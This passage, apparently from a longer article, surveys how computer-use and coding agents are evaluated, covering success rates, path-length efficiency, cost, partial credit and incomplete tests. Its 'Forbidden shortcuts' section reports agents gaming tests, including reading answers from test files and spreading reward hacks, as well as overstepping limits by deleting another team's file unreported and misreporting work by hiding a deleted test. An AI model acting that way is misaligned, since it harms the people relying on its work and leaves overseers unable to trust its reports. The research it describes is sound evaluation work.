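In other systems, the language model writes only the heuristic, and a conventional planner does the search. A bad heuristic can slow the search or lead to longer plans, but it can't make a plan invalid, because the planner still checks the conditions of every action. Guaranteeing optimal plans also requires the heuristic to be admissible, which LeanPlan's machine-checked proofs establish.

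## Since 2024: agents judged by whether the task gets done

Tests of agents that operate a computer usually examine only the result, whereas a validator for formal plans checks the conditions of every action. In OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, an agent receives an instruction such as making Bing the browser's default search engine. It sees screenshots of a desktop and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that when the agent finishes or reaches a step limit, a script inspects the machine's final state and returns a score. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass, which planning researchers would call coverage.

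Agents have improved quickly by this measure. In mid-2025, the best agent with published runs passed 41.4 percent of OSWorld's tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 56 agent setups on 50 representative tasks. The best setup scored 91.6 percent, with some credit for partly finished tasks. The human reference score on a corrected version of the benchmark is 72.4 percent.

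Nobody has written a PDDL model of a whole desktop, and many sequences of clicks lead to the same final state, so it is practical to check only the final state. But two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how many steps they take, how much they cost, whether their work is usable and whether they break any rules.

### Wasted steps

*Success weighted by path length* combines success with efficiency. For N tasks, let Sᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds at task i and 0 if it fails. Let Lᵢ be the length of a reference path and Pᵢ the number of steps that the agent took. The score is

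(1/N) Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ).

Suppose two agents both succeed 80 percent of the time on a task with a reference path of ten steps. One always takes 12 steps when it succeeds, and scores 0.8 × 10/12 = 0.67. The other takes 30, and scores 0.8 × 10/30 = 0.27. An agent that takes ten steps but succeeds only two thirds of the time also scores 0.67. If the reference path is the shortest possible, this score is the average quality ratio, with plans measured by their number of steps.

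Measuring an agent's efficiency requires reference paths for comparison. In *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two computer science students worked out a short path for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, checked each other's work and carried out the steps to confirm that they passed. They also grouped the actions a person could perform from the same screenshot, such as clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 single actions but 4.5 groups.

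Their efficiency score resembles success weighted by path length, but they also multiply the average by 1 − F/S, where F is the average number of steps on failed tasks and S is the step limit. An agent that reaches the step limit whenever it fails therefore scores zero, however efficient its successes are.

Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5, which passed 41.4 percent of the tasks, had an efficiency score of 15.6 percent against the single-action paths and 9.6 percent against the grouped ones. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those figures are the success rate divided by the two efficiency scores, so they also include the penalty for failed tasks. If an agent matched the human path on every success and used half of its budget on each failure, its efficiency score would be half its success rate. The same division would then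 give twice as many steps as necessary, although the agent wasted none on the tasks it completed.

The efficiency score is more useful for comparing agents. Two agents had the same limit of 50 steps:

| Agent | Success rate | Efficiency score, single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 34.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 23.7% | 11.0% |

The first completed more tasks, but the second wasted fewer steps. Most of the 16 agents kept roughly the same rank under both measures.

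Newer agents waste fewer actions. Aggarwal and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, completes OSWorld tasks in an average of 5.9 groups of actions. The human paths average between 2.0 and 4.5 groups, depending on the application. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of tasks and the agent decides which actions to send together.

### A good plan badly carried out

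An agent can take extra steps even when its plan is good. Abhyankar and colleagues examined the agent GTA1 on 39 tasks. In GTA1, one model decides what to do next, and a second, smaller model turns that decision into a position on the screen. In one task, the first model correctly decided to click the blue "Open" button, but the second failed to locate it, and the agent kept trying until it reached its limit of 100 steps. In 23 percent of GTA1's failures, the first model chose the correct step but the second clicked in the wrong place. The sample is small, so this percentage is only approximate.

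The task of making Bing the default search engine failed in the same way. The planning model's instruction was to scroll through the list of search engines, but the clicks kept landing near the browser's tabs. One such loop took 18 steps and 27 minutes, and cost $8.47.

An agent with a hopeless plan and one that keeps missing the right button both get a success rate of zero. They need different fixes, since a better planner would not have changed where GTA1 clicked. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by judging the plan and its execution separately, as Ahn and colleagues did with their kitchen robot.

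The causes can also combine. After a wrong click, GTA1 often took several more steps to detect the mistake, then tried new actions to get back to where it had been instead of returning directly. The wrong click was an execution error, but the slow recovery was due to poor planning.

### Time and money

Users have to wait for an agent to finish and pay for its computation, and the number of steps is an imperfect measure of both. Aggarwal and colleagues ran all their agents on the same kind of virtual machine, timed each task from the instruction to the agent's last action, and recorded the price of the model's computation. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both reached the top score of 91.6 percent and took about the same time, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, matched the score of one version of GPT-6 Astra but took 4.4 times as long.

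The number of steps also depends on what counts as a step. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6 percent, but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds because it had to wait for a new screenshot and reason again after every action.

Thinking longer can save time overall. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, has settings for how much it reasons before acting:

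| Reasoning setting | Score | Steps | Tokens generated | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 56.0 | 1,598 | 492 seconds |
| Medium | 57.6% | 32.5 | 4,125 | 268 seconds |

At the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations. With more reasoning per step, it avoided many of these attempts.

The benefit of more reasoning depends on the task, as the theory of bounded optimality would predict. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, moving from low to medium reasoning did not improve the OSWorld score but roughly doubled the time and cost. The same change raised the score from 35.3 to 59.9 percent on tasks from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark whose median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Going from medium to high added only 0.2 points there and raised the cost by 72 percent.

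These experiments measure what agents happen to spend, whereas *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest plan when they know the prices. Each task covers one part of a trip, such as choosing a restaurant, and has a fixed series of steps. The agent can use a separate tool for each step or a combined tool that covers several consecutive steps. Single-step tools cost between 15 and 25. A combined tool costs the same as the single-step tools it replaces, plus or minus a random amount.

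For example, suppose three steps cost 20, 18 and 22 separately. A tool that does the first two costs 36, and a tool that does the last two costs 43.

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three single tools | 20 + 18 + 22 = 60 |
| Combined tool for steps 1 and 2, then step 3 | 36 + 22 = 58 |
| Step 1, then combined tool for steps 2 and 3 | 20 + 43 = 63 |

All three plans work, and the second is optimal. The number of plans grows quickly with the length of the task. If a combined tool exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, there are 15 ways to complete five steps and 127 ways to complete eight.

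Qian and colleagues scored completion and optimality separately. An agent completed a task if it returned the correct answer by any route. Its route counted as optimal only if it made the same tool calls, in the same order, as the cheapest path.

| Model | Completed, 5 steps | Cheapest path, 5 steps | Completed, 8 steps | Cheapest path, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
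| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 91.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 88.8% | 6.3% |

Completion rates hardly changed as the tasks grew longer, but the share of optimal paths fell sharply. The three models would have scored nearly the same on a test of completion alone. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 matched the optimal path more often than it gave the correct answer, so in at least 3.4 percent of them it followed the optimal path and still got the answer wrong.

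In some runs, conditions changed partway through. A tool could stop working, the user's preferences could change, combined tools could disappear, or prices could change without notice. Price changes reduced performance the most, lowering GPT-5's share of optimal paths on five-step tasks by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 matched the cheapest path only 34.9 percent of the time. An agent that does not notice the new prices will keep following a plan that was optimal at the old prices.

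Requiring an exact match is strict, because a plan that costs slightly more than the optimum fails just like one that costs twice as much. The models matched the optimal path more often when Qian and colleagues increased the random differences in price, so some of the misses were probably paths that cost almost the same as the optimal one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

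### Requirements that the tests leave out

The script that checks the final state may not cover everything the user wants. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a user asks for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the way, a driving route also passes.

The same problem affects tests of programming. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. An agent receives a bug description and the project's code, and succeeds if its repair passes the tests that came with the original fix. But a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about things the tests do not cover.

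Researchers asked four active maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 repairs by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each repair. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only about 68 percent of them. Maintainers' judgments vary, so the researchers divided each agent's acceptance rate by this figure. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of an agent's repairs, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent.

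Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the bug, and some broke other parts of the program. In planning terms, these repairs were invalid plans for the real goal, but the tests were too incomplete to show it. Other repairs worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, so they are closer to valid plans of poor quality.

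The experiment shows that passing the tests was a poor guide to acceptance, but it does not establish that agents were unable to write acceptable code. Those tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a repair after a maintainer's comments.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from real code changes may check for one particular solution and reject others that would work. This was rare in the maintainers' review. They looked at repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found an acceptable repair for only one bug.

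### Forbidden shortcuts

An agent can also pass a test by doing something it should not. UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, considers a model to be cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. Such a shortcut can still be a valid plan for reaching the goal as written in the test.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did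 not report the deletion, but a script that measured only free space would have passed the run.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are uncertain, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

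Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate here, but it also reached the top OSWorld score, at $0.11 per task. There is no evidence that it cheated on OSWorld. But someone choosing an agent by success rate and price alone would have picked it without learning how it behaves when a shortcut is available.

Measuring efficiency can make this problem worse, since shortcuts are often quick. If an agent cheats to finish a ten-step task in three steps and the script passes it, success weighted by path length gives it a full point. The score from *OSWorld-Human* has no upper limit for a single task, so the same run would earn 10/3 before the penalty for failures, more than three honest ten-step runs combined.

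Cheating can account for much of a success rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that each required finding a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Without the passes that involved cheating, the average fell to 26.1 percent. Stricter instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions.

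Agents can also learn shortcuts from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any work by other agents. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated.

The problem seems rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found serious misreporting of success in about 2 percent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert, and users relying on its report would not find out.

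### The case for pass or fail

Despite these gaps, a simple test of success is worth keeping because nobody knows the optimal plan for most open-ended tasks. Efficiency can only be measured against a substitute, such as the path a human took. The human paths in *OSWorld-Human* are not always optimal. The students who wrote them mostly avoided scripts, because a typical user would not write one, so an agent that changes a whole spreadsheet with a short script can beat them.

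Partial credit, which is also common, can make an agent look more useful than it is. *OSWorld 2.0* checks about 27 points on average in the final state of each task. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 percent of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. If an agent fills in an expense claim correctly but never submits it, the employee does not get the money. Partial credit does help researchers see how far an agent got, such as whether it nearly finished the claim or never started it.

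Extra steps may also be worth taking. Suppose a quick agent does a task in ten steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a careful agent spends four more steps checking its work and succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the reference path is ten steps, success weighted by path length is 0.80 for the quick agent and 0.95 × 10/14 = 0.68 for the careful one, so the quick agent scores higher even though it fails four times as often.

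Which agent is better depends on how much effort it takes to repair a failure. The four extra steps prevent 0.15 failures on average, so checking is worthwhile if a repair takes more than about 27 steps (4/0.15). That is likely for a bank transfer and less likely for a change of font. The agents tested in *OSWorld 2.0* seem to have checked too little. They spent under 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors, and skipped checks that were needed to complete the task.

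A limit on steps or money can penalize waste even when nobody knows the optimal plan. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent that takes 12 steps still succeeds 80 percent of the time, while the one that takes 30 never does. The cost-bounded track of the 2018 planning competition used a similar limit. Such a limit doesn't prevent forbidden shortcuts, so an evaluator still has to check the agent's actions as well as the final state.
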